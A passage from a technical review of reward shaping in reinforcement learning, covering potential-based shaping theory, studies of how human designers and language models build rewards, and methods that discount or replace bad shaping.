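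They don't always do so. Suppose steps carry no penalty, the only reward besides shaping is 1 at the goal, γ is 0.99, and the end of the corridor is 10 cells from the goal. Pressing against the wall now earns 0.1 per step, as standing still did with the constant potential of −10. The estimate for pressing rises, and only random moves can get the agent out. The theorem guarantees that leaving is still optimal, but the agent may never learn this.

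### Why deep learners can settle early

Premature convergence means that the agent settles on a poor policy because it stopped exploring before it found a better one. Deep reinforcement learning is prone to this for several reasons, some unrelated to shaping.

In Q-learning, a falling estimate for one action makes the untried actions look better, which helps the agent move on from a bad choice. Policy-gradient methods lack this mechanism and can get stuck, because the agent has to try a better action before it can start to prefer it. These methods adjust the policy according to the advantage of each action the agent tries, measured against the critic's estimate for that state. If the agent keeps pressing against a wall, the critic learns that the state is bad. Pressing is then no worse than expected, so its advantage is about zero and the policy barely changes.

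The chance of trying a useful action also tends to shrink. In continuous control, the policy usually outputs a mean and a spread for each action, then samples the action from a bell curve with those values. The policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, often falls during training, because once the mean is at the best action found so far, most deviations from it earn less. Suppose a useful action must be at least 1 unit above the mean. The policy produces such an action on 2.3% of steps with a spread of 0.5, but only about three times in ten million with a spread of 0.2. Many algorithms give the policy a small bonus for entropy to slow this decline, but the bonus doesn't indicate which deviations are worth trying.

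With a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for similar inputs. Lowering the estimate for pressing against the wall may also lower the estimate for backing out, so the agent may never learn to prefer backing out.

Training budgets are also finite, so a guarantee about what happens after enough experience is of little use to a designer limited to ten million steps. Designers also often reduce exploration during a run. If the estimates haven't changed by then, halving ε makes the six-step escape 64 times less likely.

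An agent can settle too early even if the reward is correct. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that, under a heavy collision penalty, an agent that can't yet drive may correctly learn that it shouldn't, and get stuck in a local optimum of not moving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or shaping the reward by starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The objective is then correct by the end of training, but that alone doesn't ensure that the agent unlearns its early habits.

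### The same beliefs used as bonuses and as potentials

The most direct test of how the form of a shaping reward affects a deep learner comes from Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds and turning rates, controlling its ten leg joints 100 times per second. The baseline reward covered tracking the commands, moving smoothly and not falling over. They then added three common beliefs about good running:

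- The body should stay upright.
- The body should be 0.6 metres above the ground, a height they chose by hand.
- The legs should be symmetrical and not turn inwards or outwards.

Jeon and colleagues turned each belief into a formula that gives a higher score the closer the robot is to the target. In one condition, the robot received the scores themselves as a bonus on every step. In another, they used the same scores as potentials, so the robot received only the changes in score between steps. They trained ten policies in each condition and ten more with the baseline reward alone.

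The potentials gave only a small advantage in learning speed and final baseline reward. The larger differences were in reliability and in how much the designers' targets affected the robot's behaviour.

| | Baseline only | Direct bonuses | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final baseline reward | In between | Slightly the lowest | Slightly the highest |
| Variance between ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
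| Average body height | Not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |
| Legs turned inwards | Often | Corrected | Corrected |

The body height is a rare case where a designer's choice is visible in the resulting behaviour. With direct bonuses, the robot ran at almost exactly the 0.6 metres the designers had picked. With potentials, it ran about 4 centimetres higher and earned slightly more of the baseline reward, which suggests that the chosen height was a little too low.

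The inward-turned legs seem to be a case of premature convergence that happened without any shaping. Jeon and colleagues think the baseline agents adopted this gait early because its sideways stability kept them from falling. They kept it after it stopped being useful and often fell in fast turns. Shaping based on a roughly correct belief about legs, in either form, was enough to prevent this. So although shaping can lead an agent into a poor policy, it can also help the agent escape one.

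Jeon and colleagues also added each term on its own to the baseline reward and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed much less with potentials than with direct bonuses. Large direct bonuses made the robot pursue the target at the expense of running, and the bonus for staying upright did the most harm, since a running body sways and leans into turns. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of potentials is easier tuning.

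Their potentials didn't have the full guarantee, because the shaping formula used γ = 1 while the learner used 0.99. The version with matching values was unstable. As shown earlier, this mismatch leaves a direct bonus of 0.01Φ(s') on every step. Each potential had a weight of 1, while the direct bonuses had weights of 5 for posture, 2 for height and 1 for the legs. The leftover bonuses were therefore 100 to 500 times smaller than the direct ones, and they remained small even at ten times the tuned weight. The experiment thus compares strong bonuses with very weak ones, which is close enough to the theorem for practical purposes.

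The weight test shows what happens when designers give a belief too much weight, but it provides little evidence about mistaken beliefs because all three targets were sensible. The results may also be robust partly because the potentials have little effect at any weight in the range. At 100 steps per second, a score changes very little from one step to the next, and Jeon and colleagues note that the length of a time step implicitly scales these rewards.

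Müller and Kudenko's 2025 analysis helps explain the instability. With γ = 0.99 and a potential near 1, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.01 per step to earn a positive shaping reward. A robot that takes half a second to raise its posture score from 0.5 to 1 improves by 0.01 per step. With γ = 1 in the formula, it earns 0.01 on every step. With γ = 0.99, it earns about 0.005 on the first step and nothing on the last, although its posture improves at the same rate throughout. Potentials did less well in the more recent experiments on Montezuma's Revenge and on Goodall and Belardinelli's grid.

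### When the task reward is wrong

Policy invariance preserves the optimal policy of the task reward, whether or not that policy is desirable. In intensive care, for example, researchers often train treatment policies with a reward based on whether the patient survives. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEDR* that good treatment also includes the quality of recovery, and that an agent trained on survival alone may win a "Pyrrhic victory" by treating patients too aggressively.

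For example, suppose one treatment saves 80% of patients but leaves many with lasting organ damage, while a gentler one saves 79% and leaves the survivors healthy. If the only reward is 1 for survival, the harsh treatment's expected reward is higher by 0.01. Shaping with any potential preserves that difference, so a good potential would only help the agent find the harsh treatment sooner.

Xu and colleagues therefore give up invariance on purpose. Their reward is

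R = γΦ(s', t+1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where Φ scores the patient's physiological condition, C is the cost of an intervention and λ is its weight. A language model writes the code for the reward. There is no separate term for survival, which has an odd consequence. The Φ terms telescope, so they can favour recovery only through the potential of the final state. If the designer set that potential to zero, as policy invariance requires in episodic tasks, the best plan would be to treat patients as little as possible. The leftover term that Grześ warned about is what makes this reward work.

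Xu and colleagues tested the method on hospital records for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. They estimate that the resulting policies score 60% to 77% higher than the clinicians' decisions. Nobody could ethically try the policies on patients, so these are statistical estimates from past cases, and they don't show whether the new reward is closer to what patients and doctors want.

Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors in task rewards for driving. Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return.

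A reward function can pass this test and still be reckless. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example where a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips then has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours it over staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. Knox and colleagues worked out the same break-even point for the nine published rewards. None required the car to drive more safely than their estimate for a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the US. The most cautious reward would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (The calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game.)

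The rewards that come with standard benchmarks can have similar problems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a small study in which two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that training alone didn't explain this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies.

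Behavior that looks odd is not always faulty, and two raters are very few. A different benchmark provides a stronger example, in which a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. No choice of potential would lower that policy's score relative to a gentle one's.

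### What do researchers mean by human bias?

Papers on shaping often give human bias as a reason for a new method. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) mentions "human cognitive error". *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) lists human biases among the causes of misspecified rewards. *Enhancing Adversarial Policy Learning via Value-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) describes handcrafted rewards as imperfect priors that may mislead the agent. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) says that shaping tends to leak biases about how humans think a task should be done.

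These are plausible motives for the methods, but they aren't measurements. In these papers, "bias" usually means only that a person chose the reward and might have chosen badly, whereas in psychology a cognitive bias is a systematic error that many people make in the same direction. Finding out whether designers have biases in the psychological sense requires watching several of them design rewards for the same task.

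Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, did this with 30 people who had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four numbers, which were the rewards for being

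- hungry and thirsty,
- hungry but not thirsty,
- thirsty but not hungry, and
- neither.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. For 53% of them, the optimal policy under their final reward was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

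Booth and colleagues had asked the participants to think aloud, and found a common cause. In 83% of the sessions, the participant chose the numbers by ranking the four states from best to worst, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. Each number seems reasonable on its own, but together they make drinking forever the optimal policy. An agent that goes to eat will eventually get thirsty and then lose 1 per step on most of the walk back to the water, while an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking mostly earns 0.3 per step.

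This is the closest these studies come to measuring a cognitive bias, because most participants made the same mistake in the same direction. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, and mentioning it didn't always help. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet Booth and colleagues report that the same person wrote a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state.

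The mistake also supports using potentials, because a ranking of states by how good they are makes a poor reward function but a suitable potential. The study doesn't test this, since participants could only set rewards. If they had used the same numbers as a potential alongside the simple task reward, the numbers could not have changed the optimal policy, provided the usual conditions were met.

Designers commonly adjust a reward by trial and error until their agent does well. In one survey, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way, as had all eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues. This risks producing a reward suited to only one algorithm or setting. To study the problem, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions for the grid and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real goal. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and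 γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit in this sense. The criterion was fairly loose, because a final reward counted as overfit if any reward the participant had tried earlier did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

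### Can designers tell a good reward from a bad one?

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested an easier task on a version of the same grid. Their 11 participants, all experienced in reinforcement learning, saw two reward functions at a time and tried to choose the one that would train the better agent. They could also watch 12 recorded runs, ranked from best to worst. With only this information, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance.

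In another condition, the participants also saw a score for how closely each reward function's ranking of the runs matched the given ranking. They then chose correctly 93% of the time, a large improvement. But the researchers had produced the given ranking from the task's own measure of success, so the score nearly revealed the answer. The score is useful for shaping because, in endless tasks, adding a difference of potentials doesn't change it, as long as the runs being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

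Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the score on a harder problem. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or PhDs set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Six of them saw the score after each change. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the score and 20% of the time in the group that didn't (p = 0.042).

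The standard error for the group without the score was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that would result if one reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked at all. These participants adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, against 44 in the other group. They couldn't train an agent between adjustments, as a designer normally would, so the study probably understates how well unaided designers do. Still, it suggests that careful thought and many revisions don't make up for the lack of a test.

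Other studies are more favourable to human knowledge. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, had 3 experts and 48 computer science students try several ways of speeding up learning in simulated soccer, a pursuit game and Mario. Shaping was the most natural method for most designers, expert or not. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people named a few intermediate goals, which the method turned into a potential. Agents learned faster with these than with the baseline method, and human subgoals helped more than random ones. So people do know something about which states are promising, even though they may be bad at turning that knowledge into rewards.

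Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods in which a model writes a reward function as code, trains an agent on it, and revises it based on the results. Most of these functions are weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly adjusts the weights, much as a human designer would. The researchers also tested 30 ideas for improving the process, many of them their own, and found that only four clearly helped.

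## Can a learner discount or correct bad shaping?

Several methods keep outside guidance but limit the harm it can do. Some use the task reward to set how much the guidance counts, some phase it out on a schedule, and some replace the designer's guess with recorded data or a language model's output. Most still depend on something else being right, such as a value estimate, the schedule, the recorded data or the language model.

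### Learning how much the shaping should count

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping reward f by a learned weight z, which can differ between states and actions:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

A weight of 1 on the shaping reward leaves it unchanged, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. In the two-exit task, exiting from A immediately is worth 5 and going through B is worth 9. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 5 for exiting from A immediately. At full weight, that exit is worth 10, so the agent wrongly takes it. Any weight below 0.8 makes going through B the better choice again, so the learner can recover without removing the bonus entirely.

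Finding such weights is a two-level problem. The lower level trains a policy π on r̃. The upper level adjusts z so that this policy earns as much task reward as possible. If φ stands for the parameters of the network that outputs z, the upper level follows the gradient

∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s) ],

where Q is the action value under the task reward alone and both gradients are with respect to φ. This changes the weights in whatever direction makes actions with a high task value more likely. The difficulty is that z affects the policy only through training, so there is no direct formula for ∇ log π. Hu and colleagues try three approximations:

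- **Explicit mapping** gives the policy network the weights as an extra input, so that the program can calculate how the policy responds to them. This is the cheapest option.
- **Meta-gradient learning** works out how the latest policy update depended on the weights and treats everything before it as fixed.
- **Incremental meta-gradient learning** also tracks the effect of the weights on earlier updates. It needs second derivatives, and without further shortcuts its cost grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters.

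The meta-gradient rule raises the weight on a shaping reward when that reward pushes the policy in the same direction as the task reward. If they push in opposite directions, the rule lowers the weight, which can go below zero.

The first tests trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on a cart-pole task with a reward of −1 for dropping the pole and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With two discrete actions, PPO kept the pole up for about 170 of 200 steps without shaping and almost 200 with it, whether or not it learned weights for the shaping reward. The learned weights stayed positive throughout.

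Hu and colleagues then penalised the same correct pushes by 0.1. Agents that used this reward without learned weights did badly throughout training. With learned weights and continuous actions, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps and the other two methods about 180, close to PPO without shaping. The weights had become negative, so the penalty acted as a reward. New agents that started with these weights learned faster and ended with better policies than PPO alone. Much of the harm from bad shaping in this experiment therefore came from the time agents needed to learn how to correct it.

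They also trained five simulated robots with a shaping reward for using little torque, which can conflict with moving fast. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, two of the methods first reduced the torque, then raised it again, and did far better than the baselines.

Learning a single weight for the whole task is much simpler than any of the three methods, and it worked better and faster when the shaping was all helpful or all harmful. Separate weights were useful only when Hu and colleagues made the shaping helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

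This method has no policy invariance theorem. If the weights can be zero everywhere, an exact solution to the two-level problem should do at least as well as training without shaping, but the algorithm takes approximate gradient steps and may not find that solution. The problem also needs a rule for ties between policies. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two-level problem is well defined only if the shaped task has a single optimal policy or all its optimal policies do equally well on the real objective. In the example above, a weight of exactly 0.8 makes both exits worth 9 with shaping, although one is worth only 5 on the real objective.

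Learned weights can destroy the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies. If the shaping reward f is a difference of potentials, multiplying it by a constant gives another difference of potentials, but multiplying it by a weight that varies between states generally does not.

A more practical problem is that the upper level has nothing to learn from when rewards are sparse. If the agent has never reached the goal and nothing else earns a reward, it estimates the same Q for every action. The weights then stay near their starting value, which was 1 in these experiments, so a misleading bonus keeps its full strength when the agent most needs to ignore it. The cart-pole task avoids this because an untrained agent constantly drops the pole and learns something from each failure.

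Bahrpeyma adds that the extra level of optimisation creates overhead, and that random variation between training runs can obscure the effect of the shaping if the upper level compares separate runs. A recent variant, *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), chooses the shaping parameters by a validation score, aiming for policies that generalise better. In all these methods, the designer's bias has less influence as evidence builds up, but errors in evaluating the policy can now distort the shaping.

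### Fading the advice out

PIES, the alternative that Behboudian and colleagues proposed to the flawed 2015 method, doesn't try to judge the advice, only to limit how long it influences the agent's actions. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone. Separately, it learns Ψ(s, a), the expected discounted total of the expert's rewards. When it isn't exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest

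Q(s, a) + ξ Ψ(s, a).

(The original stores the negative of Ψ and subtracts it, which is equivalent.) The number ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner that starts with value estimates from guided experience. It can still find the optimal policy under the usual conditions, including enough exploration.

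In the two-exit task, suppose the expert gives a reward of 10 for the wrong exit and the agent's estimates are otherwise accurate. The wrong exit scores 5 + 10ξ and going through B scores 9, so the agent chooses the wrong exit while ξ is above 0.4. This lasts for the first 30 episodes when C = 50 and the first three when C = 5.

Behboudian and colleagues gave PIES bad advice on the 2-by-2 grid where the 2015 method had failed, and it still found the optimal policy. Good advice helped only a little there, because an agent without advice learns such a small task within a few episodes. On the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, good advice gave a clearer speed-up over Sarsa without shaping, and PIES also beat the corrected version of the 2015 method.

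However, they chose C separately for each case, and the best values on the small grid were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who knew the advice was bad could discard it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and stop using good advice too early.

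The PIES experiments also tested bad advice only on the four-cell grid. In a large sparse-reward task, an agent that spends its first hundred episodes in the wrong area may have learned almost nothing useful by the time the advice expires. A deep learner could be worse off still, since its network and stored data would both reflect the bad advice. PIES does remove the bias from the final objective, which learned weights don't guarantee. How much the bias harms learning before then depends on the designer's choice of C.

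### Potentials from recorded behaviour

Another way to reduce reliance on the designer is to estimate the potential from recordings of people or other agents doing the task. The ideal potential is V*, and standard methods exist for estimating values from recorded data. These methods can go badly wrong if the demonstrator could see something the learning agent can't.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal from either bank of a lava river. From the north bank, it can cross on a narrow plank, worth 1 in calm air and −1 in wind, or turn back for 0. The wind blows half the time. From the south bank, a bridge is worth 0.8 in any weather. The robot has no wind sensor, so the plank is worth 0 to it on average, and the south bank is better.

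Suppose the recordings come from a demonstrator who can feel the wind and crosses only when it is calm, so every recorded crossing earns 1. In a standard estimate, the north bank is worth 1 and the south bank 0.8, and a potential based on those values draws the robot towards the plank. More recordings of the same demonstrator would not correct the estimate. Statisticians call the wind an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the demonstrator's choice and the result but is missing from the data.

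Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, calculate an upper bound on the optimal value instead of trying to estimate it exactly. The recordings show what an action leads to on the occasions when the demonstrator chose it. On the other occasions nobody knows what it would have led to, so the bound assumes the best possible result. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, this gives

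V̄(s) = max over a of [ P(a|s) (R̃(s, a) + E V̄(s')) + (1 − P(a|s)) (b + max V̄) ].

P(a|s) is how often the demonstrator chose a in state s, R̃ is the average recorded reward, b is the highest possible reward, and the last maximum is over all next states.

With b = 1, the careful demonstrator's data give a bound of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the plank, so the north bank still looks better than the south. Suppose we also have recordings of a reckless demonstrator who crosses only when it is windy. Their crossings all earn −1, so the bound for the plank is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. The bound for turning back is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the higher of the two and so becomes the bound for the north bank. Both demonstrators' bounds for the north bank are valid, so the method takes the lower one, 0.5, which is below the south bank's 0.8.

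An upper bound computed from one set of recordings can't be lower than the standard estimate from the same recordings, because it replaces unknown results with the best possible ones. Data from one skilled demonstrator therefore can't correct the over-optimistic estimate it produces. The correction requires combining that data with data from a second demonstrator who used the hidden information differently.

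Li and colleagues illustrate this with a walking robot. When the robot is stable, small steps always work. When it is unstable, the right step size is decided by a coin flip that the demonstrators can see but the robot can't. The competent demonstrator always picks the right size, and the incompetent one always picks the wrong size.

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True optimal values for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 |
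| Competent demonstrator's data | 10 | 10 |
| Incompetent demonstrator's data | −23 | −42 |
| Upper bound from both | 9.0 | 9.5 |

One demonstrator's data suggest that stability doesn't matter, and the other's suggest that it is harmful. The combined bound is 4 too high in both states, so the difference between its two values is correct. In a task without discounting, the shaping reward for moving between the states depends only on that difference.

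By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential that is an upper bound on V* acts like optimistic starting values, so the agent won't overlook a good state because its estimate was too low. Li and colleagues prove a limit on regret for a version of Q-learning that gives a bonus to rarely tried actions. For episodes of H steps, the limit includes a term for each suboptimal action that normally grows with H⁶, but grows with H⁵ for actions that can be identified from the potential as poor enough. The proof requires the potential to be between V* and H.

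That condition can fail in practice because the program skips any action that never appears in a set of recordings. If a demonstrator never tried the best action in some state, the resulting "bound" may be below the true value.

In the experiments, agents crossed small grid worlds with lava and a wind that they couldn't sense. Some of the recordings came from an adventurous demonstrator who took a risky northern route, but only when there was no wind. Potentials based on the demonstrators' average, highest or lowest values slowed learning, because the agents kept trying the risky route and paying for it. With the causal bound, they learned the safe route efficiently. In an open grid without lava, all the potentials worked about equally well. (The comparison with unshaped learning says less, since the standard algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and these tasks had negative ones.)

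### The same idea in continuous control

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extend the method to robots in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*. The formula doesn't carry over directly, because any exact torque has probability zero and a program can't check every possible next state. They train one network to imitate the demonstrators and another to predict how the state changes. For the action not taken, they sample alternatives, pick the one with the best predicted outcome nearby, and add the highest reward in the data. They also average over the demonstrators' actions instead of taking the maximum, because they assume the demonstrators were competent.

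After these approximations, the result may not be a true upper bound. Using it as a potential still preserves the optimal policy under the usual conditions, but there is less reason to expect faster learning.

Each of the 18 test tasks hid one or more sensor readings, such as a joint angle, from the learner but not from the demonstrators. The learner used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. The table gives each method's best return relative to SAC without shaping.

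| Method | Mean over 18 tasks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Potential from conservative Q-learning, which ignores confounding | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Potential from T-REX, which infers a reward from demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SAC with a memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Causal potential | 1.29 | 1.09 |

The causal potential beat unshaped SAC on 15 of the 18 tasks, but on 10 of those the gap was smaller than at least one method's standard deviation across runs. One of the clearest gains was on Hopper with the thigh angle hidden, where the average best return rose from 1,450 to 2,762. When Juliani and colleagues hid all four of Hopper's position angles, no method learned a useful policy. On one version of Ant, a four-legged robot, the causal potential did worse than no shaping (2,963 against 3,750).

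The agent with a memory did far better than the causal potential on some tasks, including Hopper without its four angular-velocity readings (3,468 against 1,442), but failed on the more complex robots. It can use earlier angles to work out how fast they are changing, so part of the difficulty was missing information that no potential could supply. The theory also assumes a new, independent hidden variable at each step, whereas a hidden joint angle carries over from one step to the next.

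These methods base the potential on the demonstrators' recorded behaviour instead of the designer's beliefs. They also limit how much hidden information, one source of bias, can distort the potential. This works best with varied demonstrators, so someone still has to find a varied group.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) get the potential from a model that looks at images of the task. The human writes only a short goal, such as "Open a drawer." The method then works as follows:

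1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the program saves images of what happens.
2. The program picks random pairs of images and asks the model to compare them. The model answers 0 if the first is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
3. A smaller network learns a score u for each image. It treats e^(u₁)/(e^(u₁) + e^(u₂)) as the probability that the first image is better and adjusts the scores to fit the answers.
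4. The program squashes each score into the range 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. This keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. Terminal states get a potential of zero.
5. Every 4,000 steps, the program asks about 20 more pairs, retrains the scoring network and recalculates the stored shaping rewards.

At that rate, a million steps of training need only about 5,000 answers. The models had 8 and 16 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. (As discussed earlier, the guarantee for a changing potential depends on recalculating both terms of each stored reward.)

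Müller and Kudenko measured the models' accuracy on every pair from 100 images per task, in both orders. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%.

| Robot task | Accuracy | Learning compared with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and better than a handmade dense reward |
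| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

The answers were even less informative than some of these figures suggest. On the window task, the model picked the second image in 94% of comparisons. It picked the same image in both orders for at most 639 of the 4,950 different pairs, about 13%. This bias does limited damage because the program randomizes the order, so most of the useless answers cancel out over time. The few consistent judgements were apparently enough to speed up learning.

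Müller and Kudenko also compared potentials directly with bonuses, using RL-VLM-F, an existing method that trains the same kind of scoring network but uses its output as a reward. They added the sparse task reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. This version did about as well as the potential on the window and microwave tasks, but the bonus interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Wrong answers could make some other behaviour more rewarding than finishing the task. Each result is an average of only five runs, but the pattern matches what the theorem predicts.

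**When the model is wrong.** Müller and Kudenko controlled the error rate on the door task by replacing the model with a program that knew the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. They ran each setting 20 times. Agents generally learned faster when the answers were more accurate, with clear gains at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, they tended to do worse at first than with the sparse reward alone. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential was highest far from the goal, the agents learned the task and eventually outperformed those with no shaping.

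To explain this surprising last result, Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong potential may have made exploration more efficient even though it pointed away from the goal. Part of the reason may be that the potential is always positive, which encourages an agent to try new actions, as the constant potential of +10 discussed earlier does. The result comes from a single task that random exploration can sometimes solve, so it doesn't show that a reversed potential would be harmless in a task with a dead end.

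Designer bias remains here too, because people still choose the camera angle and the wording of the goal. In the kitchen tasks, the researchers had to tell the model where to find the light switch and which burner to turn on. The model also adds errors of its own, such as its bias toward the second image.

### Writing values directly into the critic

A language model can also supply action values without changing the reward. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) asked GPT-4o to write code that produces examples of good and bad actions, with an estimated value for each. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the program trains the critic to match these values and moves the policy towards the good actions and away from the bad ones. Training then continues on the task reward alone. This resembles using the potential as the starting values in a Q-table, except that the guesses are about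 actions as well as states.

Wu reports that Q-shaping improved sample efficiency across 20 simulated control tasks by an average of about 17% over the best baseline for each task and 55% over TD3, the algorithm it builds on. On four robot-arm tasks, its peak performance was on average 254% higher than that of the better of two methods that use a language model to write the reward.

These comparisons favour Q-shaping in two ways. Q-shaping started with 20 agents and dropped the 10 weakest early, and Eureka, a rival method, had only one round to improve its rewards instead of its usual several. Dropping weak agents doesn't fully explain Q-shaping's results, though. Even without that step, Q-shaping reached the target on all four robot-arm tasks, while TD3 by itself failed to reach it within a million steps on three of them.

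Wu calls the method unbiased because the critic eventually corrects the language model's values. The supporting theorem is about the best policy for the data the agent has collected. If a wrong value keeps the agent away from part of the task, the agent won't collect the data needed to correct the error. Unlike Müller and Kudenko, Wu didn't test the method with deliberately wrong guidance, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens.

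## Can the agent's own value estimate serve as the potential?

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*, but it is unknown until the agent solves the task. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of V* that improves during training. Several methods use that estimate, or some other summary of the agent's experience, as the potential, so the designer no longer has to guess which states are promising.

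It is less obvious why this should speed up learning, since the estimate uses only information the agent already has. In a sparse-reward task, a table of values that starts at zero stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the shaping reward is also zero until then. Any benefit must come from making better use of rewards the agent has already found.

Bahrpeyma describes an early version by Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in which the agent learns a second, coarser value function over groups of states and uses it as the potential for the original states. Value estimates can spread faster in the coarser function because it has fewer states. For example, dividing a 25-by-25 grid into 5-by-5 blocks replaces 625 cells with 25 blocks. Value estimates then have to spread through 9 blocks, rather than 49 cells, to get from a goal in one corner to the opposite corner. The drawback is that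 all cells in a block have the same potential, even if a wall separates them.

### Bootstrapped Reward Shaping

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, do without the coarse copy. Their potential is the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a).

The designer has to choose one number instead of a function over all states, and the change takes a single line of code in existing value-based algorithms. With this potential, one round of updates replaces each Q(s, a) with

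TQ(s, a) = E[ R + γ(1 + η) max Q(s', a') ] − η max Q(s, b),

where the first maximum is over actions a' in the next state and the second is over actions b in the current one.

The potential now changes whenever the estimates do, so the 1999 theorem for fixed potentials doesn't show that learning will settle. Adamczyk and colleagues prove this separately for tables of values:

1. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. In any state, their highest values also differ by at most d.
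2. After one round, the term containing γ(1 + η) differs between the tables by at most γ|1 + η|d, and the last term by at most |η|d.
3. The new tables therefore differ by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)d. If the factor in front of d is below 1, each round brings the tables closer together, so all starting tables lead to the same final one.
4. For η between −1 and 0, the factor is always below 1. For positive η, it is below 1 only if η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

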